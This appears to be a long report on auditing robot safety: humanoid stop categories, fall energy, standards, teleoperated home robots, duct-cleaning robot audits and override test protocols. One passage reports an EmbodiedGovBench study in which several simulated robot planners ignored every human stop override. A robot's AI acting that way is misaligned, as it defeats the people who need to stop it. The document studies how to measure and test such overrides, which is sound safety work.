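| The robot reports danger | Leave a dummy in one aisle and a fallen box in another | Whether an alert arrives, and after how long |
| The supervisor can only stop, start or make safe | Try every command on the supervisor's screen | Any extra commands, and the time each stop takes |
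| The robot's safety functions still work | Order a start with the dummy in front of the robot | Whether the robot moves |
| Orders depend on a clear view | Cover the camera, then order a start and a stop | Which orders work, and whether the robot stops by itself |
| The robot cannot run without the function | Log the supervisor out, then disconnect the network | How far each robot travels before it halts |
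| The robot stays in its intended area | Compare its current map with the manufacturer's instructions | Areas that somebody has added since delivery |

These tests need a cleared floor and a second way to stop the robots, because some robots will fail.

The results need figures, because "the robot stops when the connection fails" can describe very different stopping distances. For example, a robot might travel at 1.5 metres per second, wait 2 seconds before treating the connection as lost, and then slow by 1 metre per second every second. It would cover 3 metres while waiting and about 1.1 metres while braking, or about 4.1 metres in total. That may be harmless if its own sensors still detect people, but if the same fault disables those sensors, the robot could hit somebody. The regulation requires that a lost connection not create a hazard, but it sets no limit in seconds or metres.

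Auditors should also count how many aisles the supervisor can see on camera. If the supervisor can see 46 of 50, the other four matter most after a stop, when someone may have walked in to free a jammed robot. A remote start should not work in those aisles until the supervisor can see them.

The auditor must do the remaining check, on staffing, at night and without warning. Suppose the auditor triggers one alert on each of ten nights. The supervisor answers seven, taking between 40 seconds and 6 minutes, and nobody answers the other three. If the equipment delivered every alert and the screen stayed logged in, the manufacturer may have met the supervisory requirement on all ten nights, but the warehouse still needs a new rota.

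## Stopping a humanoid robot

In early June 2026, a video spread online of a humanoid robot kicking a young child during a martial arts performance. Nisevic and Ge (2026), in *When a Robot Kicks a Child*, report that the child was not seriously hurt. The robot, a Chinese model called the Unitree G1, was performing for Children's Day at the Urumqi Botanical Garden, according to da Costa, in *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China*. Futurism reports that the robot was wearing a blue clown wig and that its roundhouse kick to the stomach made the child double over.

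Most of the public debate was about who should pay. Nisevic and Ge would first ask why the robot was able to hurt a child. They ask whether it could perceive its surroundings well enough, whether its safety limits were right, and whether anyone was "meaningfully in control". The video doesn't show who had a stop control, whether the control worked, or how long that person would have needed to stop the robot. Nobody appears to have published those facts, so it is unclear whether human control failed or was never there.

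A stop button would probably not have helped once the kick had begun. If a kick takes half a second and a supervisor needs one second to react, the foot lands first, so the supervisor has to act while the child is still approaching. If the child runs towards the robot at 2 metres per second, the supervisor takes 1 second to press the button and the robot takes another 0.5 seconds to stop, the child covers 3 metres in that time. The audience therefore has to stay at least 3 metres beyond the furthest point the robot's foot can reach, and a rope to keep people back would have been more effective than a remote control.

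The robot's autonomy grade would not have served as a warning. If the routine was a fixed sequence programmed in advance, the Foundation for American Innovation's planning test would rate the robot non-autonomous, the lowest of its three grades.

Malayil reports in *Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicks child during public demonstration in China* that earlier in 2026 another G1 lost its balance during a performance and injured a nearby man's nose. A stop button does little once a robot is already falling, and on some humanoids pressing it could cause the fall.

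### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop by what happens to the power that drives the machine's motors.

| Category | Power to the motors | A bolted-down arm | A two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Brakes clamp the joints and the arm stays where it is | Can no longer balance, and falls |
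| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | Slows smoothly, then the brakes clamp | Can sit or kneel first, if its balance control still works |
| 2 | Stays on | Holds its position with its motors | Stands still and keeps balancing |

For an arm bolted to a factory floor, a category 0 stop is simple and reliable. It needs no working software, and the bolts keep the arm upright. A humanoid needs power to stay upright, because it balances by constantly making small corrections with its ankles, hips and feet. Brakes on its joints would not prevent a fall, because a robot with locked joints topples as one rigid piece.

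Category 2 avoids the fall but leaves the motors powered, so a software fault could still move an arm or a leg. The standard therefore allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. A humanoid's emergency stop has to end with the power off, so the robot should first get into a position it can hold without power. That takes time, during which the robot is still moving.

Category 1 also has a weakness that matters more for a humanoid than for an arm. A controlled descent requires the software, sensors and leg motors to work for another second or two, and a fault in one of these may be why somebody pressed the button.

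### How hard a humanoid falls

Boston Dynamics (2026) says its humanoid, Atlas, is 1.9 metres tall and weighs 90 kilograms. If its mass is spread evenly from head to foot, its centre of mass is 0.95 metres above the floor. A fall then releases 90 × 9.81 × 0.95, or about 840 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram toolbox dropped from 8.5 metres.

A person in the way would receive only part of that energy, and how much depends on where they are. The table treats Atlas as a rigid rod that pivots at its feet and is leaning 3 degrees when the power goes off.

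| Who is in the way | Robot's angle from upright on impact | Time since the power went off | Speed of the robot's head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody standing 0.95 m away | 30° | 1.1 seconds | 2.7 m per second |
| Somebody kneeling 1.65 m away | 60° | 1.3 seconds | 5.3 m per second |
| Somebody lying with their head 1.9 m away | 90° | 1.5 seconds | 7.5 m per second |

A real robot would bend at the knees and waist unless its joints locked, so these speeds are closer to the worst case than the typical one. But the order of the rows should hold. A person kneeling to pick something up is in more danger than a person standing next to the robot, and has hardly any more time to move. A child's head is also closer to the second row than the first.

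The energy released in a fall depends as much on weight as on height, so a 30-kilogram robot as tall as Atlas would release a third as much energy as Atlas. Digit 5, a humanoid for factories and warehouses, is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*. By the same method, it would release about 1,150 joules if it fell from standing. If it sat down first and its centre of mass sank to 0.4 metres, about 510 joules would remain, and it would be much less likely to fall.

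### How Agility Robotics changed Digit's stop

In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics, the American company that makes Digit, says its third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Its engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot. If communication between the two failed, the robot fell, which the company says created risks it had not accounted for.

For most machines, stopping when the signal is lost is the cautious choice, and the EU's Machinery Regulation requires it of remote-controlled machines. But when a weak radio link caused Digit to stop, the 1.8-metre robot fell over.

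Agility Robotics then moved the safety controller on board. The controller is an industrial computer, separate from the main control system, that can intervene if the main system has a bug or makes a bad decision. Engineers also added a category 1 stop and a handheld control for the customer's staff. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety computer meets performance level d, the second-highest of five reliability grades for safety controls. At that level, a dangerous failure should occur less than once in a million hours of operation.

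That figure covers the safety functions but not the robot's balance. A safety computer can cut the power when the main system malfunctions, but it is unclear whether Digit can still sit down if the fault is in the software that balances it. Agility Robotics did not consider these changes enough to guarantee people's safety. Every Digit it has deployed works behind barriers that keep staff away when the robot could move dangerously or fall.

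Descriptions of the stop controls can be ambiguous too. Automation World lists the category 1 stop and an emergency stop button that "immediately" halts all movement as separate features. The heise online article *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* also describes a switch that stops all movement immediately. The robot will fall when staff press the button if "immediately" means category 0, but not if the button triggers the category 1 stop. Somebody has to press it with the robot in a harness to find out which stop it triggers.

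Digit 5, which Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to work without barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The robot can also step aside or stand still, and Türkiye Gazetesi reports that it can switch off its motors. Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, the aim is to avoid relying on a simple off switch that leaves staff to restart the robot.

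Having the robot sit down when someone approaches is a better design than cutting the power, but it depends on detecting people early. If detecting a person and sitting down take 2.5 seconds together, somebody walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 4 metres in that time. The robot could fall on anyone within about 1.8 metres, so it has to detect the person almost 6 metres away to be seated before they come within that range. At the corner of a warehouse aisle, it may not be able to detect them until they are 2 metres away. Buyers can't yet check how Digit 5 performs there, since early access is not due until the first half of 2027.

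Digit 5 uses AI algorithms to detect people, and Agility Robotics runs them on a computer that Nvidia designed for safety functions. An AI detector can fail to recognise a person who is crouching or half hidden behind a pallet. The stop button therefore still matters, and it should be wired to work independently of the AI model that plans the robot's actions, because that model may be what has gone wrong.

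### Standards for robots that have to balance

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, deals mostly with robot arms. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 its installation. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity, which matters for stopping because an intruder who can change a robot's settings may be able to disable its limits. But the standard was not meant for machines that fall over when they lose power. heise online notes that safety standards exist for stationary robots but not yet for robots like humanoids, and says that such robots should at least meet the existing standards in the meantime.

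A certificate that mentions ISO 10218 may also cover only a small part of the standard. In February 2026, the certification company SGS verified that a series of DOBOT robot arms met the cybersecurity elements of Part 1, such as access control, secure communication and software updates. A customer who saw only "ISO 10218" on the certificate might assume that SGS had also tested the stop button.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines its scope as robots, with any number of legs or with wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told a conference in February 2026 that the industry could not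 easily agree on what a humanoid is. The experts therefore grouped robots by whether they fall when the power fails. This is a much better basis for a safety rule than shape, since a robot with a humanoid upper body on a heavy wheeled base can stop without falling over.

Little is public about what the draft standard will require when a humanoid stops. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by a company in the working group, says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. For example, the standard might require that a robot not fall on anyone when it stops, but let the manufacturer decide whether it sits, kneels or leans on something. Manufacturers would have room to improve their designs, but each auditor would have to decide what counts as proof. Companies that make humanoids or their parts are also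 helping to write the standard, and while they know best how these robots fail, they have an interest in requirements they can already meet.

According to TecnoAndroid, the committee was still reviewing the draft in September 2026, and ISO's 89 eligible member countries were to vote on it afterward. Franklin gave a publication target of about May 2028 and called that fast for a standard. A second part, on deploying these robots in a particular place, will follow.

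Even a finished ISO 25785-1 would not have applied to the show in Urumqi, because the draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose operator has sole control of their speed and direction. That could include many show robots, such as the Unitree H1, which its user controls with a handheld joystick, according to ScienceAlert's *viral footage of robot headbutting woman raises safety questions*. Nisevic and Ge put worldwide installations of humanoids at about 16,000 in 2025 and expect a cumulative total above 100,000 by 2027, so most of those robots will be installed before the standard exists.

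### Home robots with a remote driver

The draft does not cover homes either. ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, would apply there, but its current edition dates from 2014, and the revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), was still unpublished in April 2026.

Some home robots can be controlled by their own software or by a remote operator. 1X has offered to have its staff operate its home humanoid, NEO, from a distance when the software cannot manage a chore. ScienceAlert notes that people in a control centre can also direct Tesla's Optimus. This is teleoperation, unlike Waymo's remote assistance. The robot's autonomy therefore changes during the day, from a good deal when its software is in control to none when a person operates it.

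Suppose the log of such a robot for one week contains these entries.

| Chore | Minutes under software | Minutes under a remote operator | Share under software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying laundry | 50 | 0 | 100 percent |
| Loading the dishwasher | 10 | 30 | 25 percent |
| Opening the door to a courier | 0 | 10 | 0 percent |
| All chores | 60 | 40 | 60 percent |

As with the hospital delivery robot's functions, no single grade fits these chores. The overall share of time under software control also changes for reasons unrelated to the robot's abilities. If the family washed twice as many clothes the next week, it would rise to 110 minutes out of 150, or 73 percent, with the same software.

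An audit is more accurate with one entry for each mode. For this robot, the first might read "carries laundry without intervention" and the second "a remote operator controls all movement at the front door". The record also needs the rule for switching between modes, including who can start a switch, whether the household has to agree, and how people in the room can tell whether software or a person is in control. A parent may reasonably let a child play near the robot when it is run by software that has moved safely through the room many times, but feel differently when it is run by a stranger who is new to the job.

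Audits should test the switch from operator to software control. If the connection drops while the operator is guiding the robot down a step with a basket in its arms, the software has to take over in the middle of a movement it did not plan. Cutting the power would be the worst response, and the best is probably to stand still with the power on, then sit down if nobody reconnects.

The household and the operator also may not see the same things in an emergency. The operator sees what the robot's cameras show, which may not include a toddler behind its legs. A parent in the room can see the toddler but may have to find a phone, open an app and rely on the Wi-Fi to stop the robot. A button on the robot's body avoids that delay, but the parent has to stand close enough for the robot to fall on them.

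Some safeguards work without anyone having to react. According to *Humanoid robots and the law*, a guide by the law firm Hill Dickinson, 1X has limited its robots' ability to handle heavy, sharp or hot objects. A robot that never picks up a kettle can't spill it on someone, whether the robot is acting autonomously or under remote control. It is worth checking that the limit also applies to the remote operator, who may be under pressure to finish the chore.

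### Grading what a humanoid can do

In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft guideline that proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including standard methods for grading their capabilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft defines a humanoid as an AI-driven machine with a human-like form that can autonomously perform complex tasks. A robot that repeats a fixed kung fu routine, or one that a person drives by joystick, might not meet that definition even if it has a human-like form.

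A capability grade would help a factory manager decide whether a robot can do the work, but would be little help in judging how it stops. A robot that learns to handle more kinds of boxes may earn a higher grade and still fall the same way when it loses power. The guideline treats safety as a separate subject for standards and proposes a unique identifier for every humanoid, which an inspector could use to match an accident to one robot's software versions and earlier faults.

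### EmbodiedGovBench and the response to a human override

Software can also fail to obey a stop command. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well people can govern robots, included a test of this. In 25 simulated household episodes, a supervisor interrupted the robot mid-task to stop it, change the task's limits or end a chain of actions. The researchers recorded whether the robot detected the order, complied with it, kept its task records consistent and logged the intervention.

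They compared four planners, the programs that choose a robot's actions. The first considers only whether an action will help complete the task. The second scores each action by how likely it is to work. The third writes computer code to combine actions. The fourth, the governed planner, is the first planner with an added filter that checks permissions and monitors for overrides. The last column of the table gives the benchmark's composite score, which averages results from 125 episodes on several subjects besides overrides.

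| Planner | Noticed the override | Complied | Completed the task | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only | 0 percent | 0 percent | 100 percent | 0.58 |
| Action-scoring | 0 percent | 0 percent | 100 percent | 0.72 |
| Code-writing | 56 percent | 40 percent | 92 percent | 0.64 |
| Governed | 100 percent | 100 percent | 52 percent | 0.94 |

The zeros and the perfect scores mostly reflect how the researchers built the planners. Two had no way to detect an override, and one had a component built to detect them. The code-writing planner is more informative. It detected some overrides only because its code happened to check for changes, and it did not comply with all of those it detected. Someone who saw its stop command succeed once could easily have concluded that the command worked reliably.

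The governed planner completed a low share of its tasks. Some of the unfinished tasks are not faults, because a robot that obeys an order to stop may leave the table half laid. A buyer who compared only completed tasks would choose one of the two planners that ignored every order.

The composite score has a similar problem. The action-scoring planner never complied but scored 0.72, while the code-writing planner complied 40 percent of the time and scored 0.64. The action-scoring planner was better at avoiding forbidden actions, and in the average this outweighed its failure to respond to people. Qin and colleagues recommend reporting each dimension separately alongside the composite, and their results support this.

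The measure of speed needs the same caution. Response latency, where lower is better, is 0.5 for the governed planner and 0.84 for the code-writing one, without a clear unit. The two planners that never responded have a latency of zero, which makes them the fastest by this measure. A robot that doesn't respond should either have no latency recorded or be given the longest time the test allows.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that high scores predict safer robots in use. They simulated the planners' designs instead of running the original systems. Their robots also do not need to balance, so a stop command counts as a success if the software executes it.

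With a real humanoid, the tester could repeat the 25 interruptions over a padded floor, some while the robot is standing, some while it is carrying a box and some while it is in the middle of a step. In each trial, the tester would measure how long the robot takes to begin obeying and how long it takes to reach a safe state. Suppose it begins to obey within 0.3 seconds in all 25 trials but falls in three, each time with one foot off the ground. Its software complied every time, but the robot stopped safely in only 22 trials.

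## An audit of robots that clean hospital ventilation ducts

In *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026) used robots that clean hospital ventilation systems in the EU to try out a method for turning legal duties into checks an auditor can carry out. Some of the evidence about these robots came from simulation, which Qin and colleagues also used to test overrides.

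A duct robot works where nobody can see it directly. If it pushes dust into a ward, mould spores in the dust could infect patients with weak immune systems. The robot might also fall down a vertical shaft or injure a technician who reaches through an access panel while its brush is turning.

The audit covered robots that learn to control their movements through reinforcement learning. A program tries movements, receives a numerical reward when they go well, and gradually uses the higher-scoring ones more often. Engineers usually train it in a simulator, because it needs a huge number of attempts and many early ones end in a crash. The result is a policy, typically a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers can look up every number in the network but usually can't tell from the numbers what the robot will do at an unfamiliar bend. Lucaj and colleagues call this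 "policy opacity".

Traditional industrial robots were easier to check. *Physical AI*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that they repeated programmed movements in a shielded cell and stopped if a workpiece was out of place. An auditor could compare such a robot with its script, which isn't possible with a learned policy because it has no script.

### Several companies behind one robot

Responsibility for these robots is also split among several parties. One company might train the policy and another build the machine, while a cleaning firm employs the supervisor and the hospital decides which ducts to clean and when. All four could have accurate paperwork even if nobody can stop the robot. The first company might have shown that the policy halts the robot within half a second of a stop command, and the second that the radio works at 50 metres in the open, and the supervisor's training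 record might be complete. But unless someone has tested it, nobody knows whether a stop command gets through 50 metres of metal duct.

Good records can at least show who has to answer each question. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides separate templates for an AI system's data, its models and the application that uses them. The team responsible for each part fills in its template, refers to the other templates and keeps every version unchanged, so that an auditor can reconstruct the system's state on a given day. The researchers tried the application template on a system that monitors safety on construction sites with video and sensors. That system doesn't control wheels or brushes, so a robot's auditor would have to add a record of the hardware and another of tests on the complete machine.

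### From legal duties to checks

Lucaj and colleagues translated duties in the AI Act, including risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale, into audit criteria. A duty such as "human oversight" is too general for a robot to pass or fail, so the auditor has to decide what would meet it in a particular place. The table gives illustrative criteria for a duct robot.

| Duty | Criterion an auditor could check | Evidence |
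|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Every hazard on the list, such as dust entering a ward, has a safeguard that somebody has tested in a real duct | The hazard list and the test results |
| Human oversight | The supervisor can stop the wheels and the brush from the furthest point of the duct within 5 seconds | Timed stops on site |
| Monitoring after sale | The manufacturer learns of every jam and failed stop within a week | The manufacturer's fault reports, compared with the hospital's own records |

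The auditor has to work out the 5 seconds in the second row from the hazard, because it isn't in the law. If the robot moves at 0.2 metres per second and its camera shows a vertical shaft from 1 metre away, the supervisor has to react and the robot has to stop within a total of 5 seconds.

A main finding was that auditing helped with compliance and improved the system when it began early in development. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) supports this with a trial audit of the vision module of GARMI, a care robot. GARMI's developers had done a substantial ethical analysis of its design, but their management of data and models had not yet produced enough records to audit the whole system. Developers can still start keeping such records at an early stage. However, an auditor who helps shape a design is less independent when judging it later, so someone else should do the final check.

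The July 2026 amendment exempted machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act's high-risk duties, so an auditor should now describe the criteria as good practice or as preparation for the Machinery Regulation's upcoming requirements. The exemption probably suits a duct robot better than a surgical one. Sidley suggests that AI for movement and collision avoidance may count as part of the machinery, while AI that recognises tissue or recommends treatment more likely belongs to a medical device.

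According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment also simplifies documentation for smaller companies. This may help organisations with few resources, for which Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt intended their method.

### Simulated ducts and real ones

The audit's most important finding is that evidence from simulation does not guarantee safety in the real world. Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt conclude that existing audit methods are insufficient for robots because the methods were designed mainly for software and for systems that learn from labelled examples.

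The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and in reality. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides it into four parts, all of which could affect a duct robot. Dust on the lens can make the camera image differ from the simulated one (the observation gap). A weak battery can make the motors push less hard than they did in the simulator (the action gap). The wheels may slip on grease that the simulator didn't include (the transition gap). Finally, the simulator may reward the robot for every surface it brushes, while the hospital cares where the dust goes (the reward gap). If the reward gap is large, a robot could score perfectly in the simulator and still not do what the hospital wants.

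An experiment with a different robot shows that the gap between simulated and real performance can be large. *Learning Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion for Narrow Pipe Inspection* (2024) reports tests of a four-legged Unitree Go2, trained to walk through pipes, in simulated pipes and in real plastic pipes of the same sizes, 60 and 40 centimetres across. With the same policies, the robot succeeded much less often in the real pipes. The researchers attributed this to swaying pipes, slippery inner surfaces and noisy sensors. A robot with wheels or tracks might cope better with a slippery pipe than one that has to place its feet. But the real pipes matched the simulated ones in size, whereas a hospital's ducts may have dents, joints and repairs that nobody has measured.

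The detailed statistics cover selected successful runs in the real pipes. This is reasonable for showing how the robot walks when things go well, but an auditor needs data on the failed runs more.

Running more simulated trials cannot make up for something the simulator leaves out. If a duct robot obeys all of 10,000 simulated stop commands, its failure rate in the simulator is probably below 0.03 percent. But if the simulator delivers every command instantly, it can never produce a failure in which metal walls block the radio signal. Twenty successful stops in a real duct are much weaker statistical evidence, since a failure rate of 14 percent would still be plausible, but they test the robot where metal walls can block the signal.

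Simulation is still useful for tests that would wreck a real robot, such as cutting its power above a shaft. An auditor can also use it to find the bends and slopes where the robot does worst, then test those first in the building.

### The Fraunhofer catalogue

An auditor usually starts with documents. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, sets out what the documents on an AI system should contain. They should give the system's level of autonomy, out of four, and explain what that level means in practice and why it is appropriate. Three of the levels have familiar names, but their definitions differ from the usual ones for robots.

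| Level in the catalogue | What it means there | Where it would put a robot's supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | The AI only assists, and starts nothing further until a person confirms | In the loop |
| Human-in-the-loop | The AI completes no task without a person, who can also correct automatic decisions afterwards | In the loop, but only for actions that wait for approval |
| Human-on-the-loop | The AI normally works alone, and a person can't intervene at every point but can correct decisions afterwards | On the loop only if the person can intervene in time |
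| Human-out-of-the-loop | The AI completes tasks alone even when errors occur, and a person only sets it up or decides whether to use it | Out of the loop |

Correction afterwards makes sense for the catalogue's own examples of human-on-the-loop, such as a spam filter or an automated credit decision, because a user can retrieve a lost e-mail and a bank can reverse a refusal. But a supervisor who reads the next morning that a robot blew dust into a ward can't undo any resulting infection. This supervisor might still be on the loop by the catalogue's definition, so an auditor who copies the level from the manufacturer's file should also copy the definition.

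The example for the highest level is a robot vacuum cleaner, which fits poorly. Many of these robots need help when they get caught on a cable, and anyone in the room can pick them up.

The catalogue is strongest on the consequences of switching a system off. Poretschkin and colleagues ask who would shut it down, in what circumstances and how, and how the organisation would manage without it. They warn that people can come to depend on a system so heavily that they can no longer realistically shut it down. A supervisor might well hesitate to stop a duct robot if an operating theatre's ventilation would have to stay off until somebody retrieved it. The hospital should know in advance how long a retrieval takes.

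The catalogue's weakness is that an untested override can satisfy its chapter on autonomy and control. Poretschkin and colleagues mark their requirements with abbreviations that appear to stand for documents, processes and tests. Several of their fairness measures are marked for tests, but those on intervening, supervising and shutting down are marked only for documents and, for supervision, a process. The chapter refers readers to the one on functional safety for intervention in abnormal situations, so an auditor should check both.

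Each chapter of this kind starts with a grade of low, medium or high, and an auditor who grades autonomy and control as low can skip the detailed requirements. The grade depends on how strongly the AI affects people's ability to perceive a situation and to act, and only marginally on physical injury. An application that plans routes is one example of a low grade, so one auditor might also give a low grade to a robot that plans its path through a duct. But Poretschkin and colleagues also assign high requirements to systems that offer few ways to intervene, so another auditor could grade the same robot high and spend days on questions that the first one skipped.

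### Reading the code

A manufacturer's documents may describe an older version of the software, or one that its engineers never finished. The code is closer to what the robot will run. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested how much a reader can learn from code alone. They studied ten AI agents, programs that use language models to plan and carry out tasks, all built with the AutoGen framework. None was a robot, but they note that an agent able to run its own code could also control physical equipment.

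Three researchers rated each application's autonomy on five attributes, with three levels for each.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited access to the internet, memory and computing power | Full access to the internet and the machine it runs on |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Interaction has no set end |
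| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

GPT-Academic, one of the applications, got the lowest autonomy rating for consulting the user and the highest for its actions, environment and orchestration. A single "medium" grade would hide this difference.

The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed least about actions (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools to the framework. Raters can therefore disagree about what a program can do even when they have all of its code.

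Ratings for human involvement were more consistent (0.65), but they can still be misleading. In both the Dream Team and GraphRAG applications, one agent involves a person and the agents that carry out the work do not. But Dream Team got the highest autonomy rating on this attribute and GraphRAG the lowest, possibly because Dream Team uses the person as a fallback and GraphRAG uses the person as its main source of input.

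An AutoGen agent set to "always" ask for human input can still go ahead after a delay when nobody answers, if the developer has also set up an automatic reply. The automatic reply moves the agent from Sheridan and Verplank's level 5 to something like level 6, where the machine acts unless a person objects in time. An auditor who searched the code only for the word "always" would miss this, and the manual may not mention it.

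For a duct robot, an auditor could read the code to check whether a stop command takes priority over the policy and whether the robot stops when it loses the signal. This is inexpensive and endangers nobody. But the auditor cannot tell from the code how a learned policy will behave on a greasy slope, because that depends on the policy's trained weights and on the grease. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that code inspection misses behaviour that emerges only in use and can overlook dependence on outside resources such as a network connection.

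### Marking a robot's movements

People have to watch a robot to find out what its learned policy does. In *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, Bharadhwaj (2021) proposed that several auditors divide the robot's movements during a task into segments and mark each one as acceptable or not. An acceptable segment must be both safe and in line with what people want. The auditors then report the share of acceptable segments for each task on a sheet that goes to the customer with the robot.

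Bharadhwaj's sample sheet gives 0.87 ± 0.11 for one task and 0.52 ± 0.08 for another, as illustrations rather than measurements. The number after each ± measures how much the auditors disagreed, but a reader could easily mistake it for uncertainty about how the robot will behave next time.

The human markers can catch faults that nobody thought to test for. In one of Bharadhwaj's examples, a robot has to move a cup of water across a table with electronic equipment on it. A test that checks only where the cup ends up would pass a robot that splashed the equipment on the way, while a person watching would mark that segment as unacceptable. Reporting results by task would also let a hospital use the robot for straight ducts and keep it out of vertical ones.

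The share of acceptable segments depends on how long the segments are. Suppose a duct robot works for 10 minutes and makes one dangerous movement that lasts 2 seconds. If the auditors use 10-second segments, 59 of 60, or 98 percent, are acceptable. With one-minute segments, 9 of 10, or 90 percent, are acceptable. With either length, a near fall into a shaft counts the same as a missed patch of dust, so the sheet should describe the worst segment in words.

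Bharadhwaj did not present the proposal as ready for use. In its most ambitious part, auditors watch the robot during training and change its reward when it misbehaves, but he called it impractical to expect people to do this for hours or days. Marking a trained robot's movements takes much less work, but auditors see only how it behaves under the conditions in which they watch it. A perfect score is no evidence that the stop button works if nobody presses it during the 10 minutes they watch.

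Each method could miss the same fault. For example, the robot might stop on command in the workshop but keep going when it is beyond the second bend of a metal duct, because the command never reaches it there.

| Evidence | What the auditor would probably find |
|---|---|
| Documents | A remote stop, a trained supervisor and a plan for shutting down |
| Code | A stop command that takes priority over the policy; perhaps also a missing rule for lost signals, if the auditor looks for one |
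| Marked movements | Acceptable segments throughout, because nobody needed to stop the robot |
| A stop command sent beyond the second bend | A robot that keeps moving |

### A protocol for testing an override on site

The tests should be run in a section of duct that serves no patients, with a second way to stop the robot, such as a switch on its power cable or a line to pull it back. They measure the robot and the supervisor separately, because takeover times vary a good deal between people and a fast robot can't make up for a supervisor's slow response.

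1. **Who triggers it.** In the machine trials, the auditor sends the stop command. In the supervisor trials, the auditor creates a fault, such as an obstacle in front of a shaft, and the person who would normally be on duty has to notice it and respond without warning. The manufacturer's engineers can watch but don't touch the controls.
2. **Under what load.** Half of the machine trials use the hardest normal conditions, with the brush at full speed, a low battery and a downward slope. The supervisor does the usual work of the shift, including watching any other robots.
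3. **How often.** The auditor runs 60 machine trials, 20 each near the access panel, beyond the second bend and at the furthest point. Twenty supervisor trials follow over several weeks, because people who have just seen one test will expect another. The auditor also cuts the connection several times at each place without sending any command.
4. **What to time.** The clock starts when the fault becomes visible. The auditor notes when somebody sends the command, when the wheels stop, when the brush stops and when the robot reaches a safe state.
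5. **What to log.** Each entry gives the software version, the place, the load, the times and the distance travelled. It also records whether the robot stayed still after somebody released the stop. Failed trials stay in the log, with "no response" instead of a time.

If all 60 machine trials succeed, an overall failure rate above 5 percent is unlikely for the mix of places and loads in the test. The 20 trials at the furthest point are weaker evidence by themselves, so a hospital that mostly cleans long ducts should run more trials there.

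The auditor needs a separate record of when each command went out. A robot can't log a command it never receives, so its own records might show perfect responses even if some commands never reached it.

Separate stopping times for the wheels and the brush matter too. Suppose that in one supervisor trial the command goes out after 4.2 seconds, the wheels stop after 4.9 and the brush stops after 7.4. At 0.2 metres per second, the robot travels 98 centimetres and stops just short of a shaft 1 metre away. But a technician who reaches through the access panel as soon as the robot stands still could touch the brush, which keeps turning for another 2.5 seconds.

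A new version of the policy requires new machine trials, because the robot may brake differently. The supervisors' measured response times can still be used if the staff, alerts and display have not changed.

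## Rating one robot on several scales

A single grade would leave out most of what an auditor learns from timing a robot's stops and its supervisor's responses. Two schemes use several scales instead. A working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the first, ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), in the 2000s. The second is a company's 2026 proposal to rate what a robot may do at a particular site.

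### The three axes of ALFUS

The ALFUS group, made up of government agencies and their contractors, held 17 workshops between 2003 and 2007. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) uses a washing machine to explain why one scale was not enough. The machine completes a wash without help, so it would rank near the top of a scale that measured only independence from people. ALFUS therefore also rates the complexity of the mission and of the environment. The table paraphrases its reference levels.

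| Level | Human independence | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost no human interaction | Several teams work together and plan everything as they go | Very few possible actions succeed, and risk is at its highest |
| 7 | A person sets strategic goals and interacts for 6 to 35 percent of the time | A team task with a lot of planning on the spot | Highly dynamic and complex |
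| 4 | A person sets tactical goals, approves decisions and interacts for 36 to 65 percent of the time | One vehicle's task with limited planning on the spot | Dynamic but simple |
| 1 | A person decides, gives waypoints and interacts for 66 to 95 percent of the time | A single skill | Static and simple |
| 0 | Remote control | The simplest tasks | Static and simple |

The levels in between have no descriptions, so raters have to interpolate.

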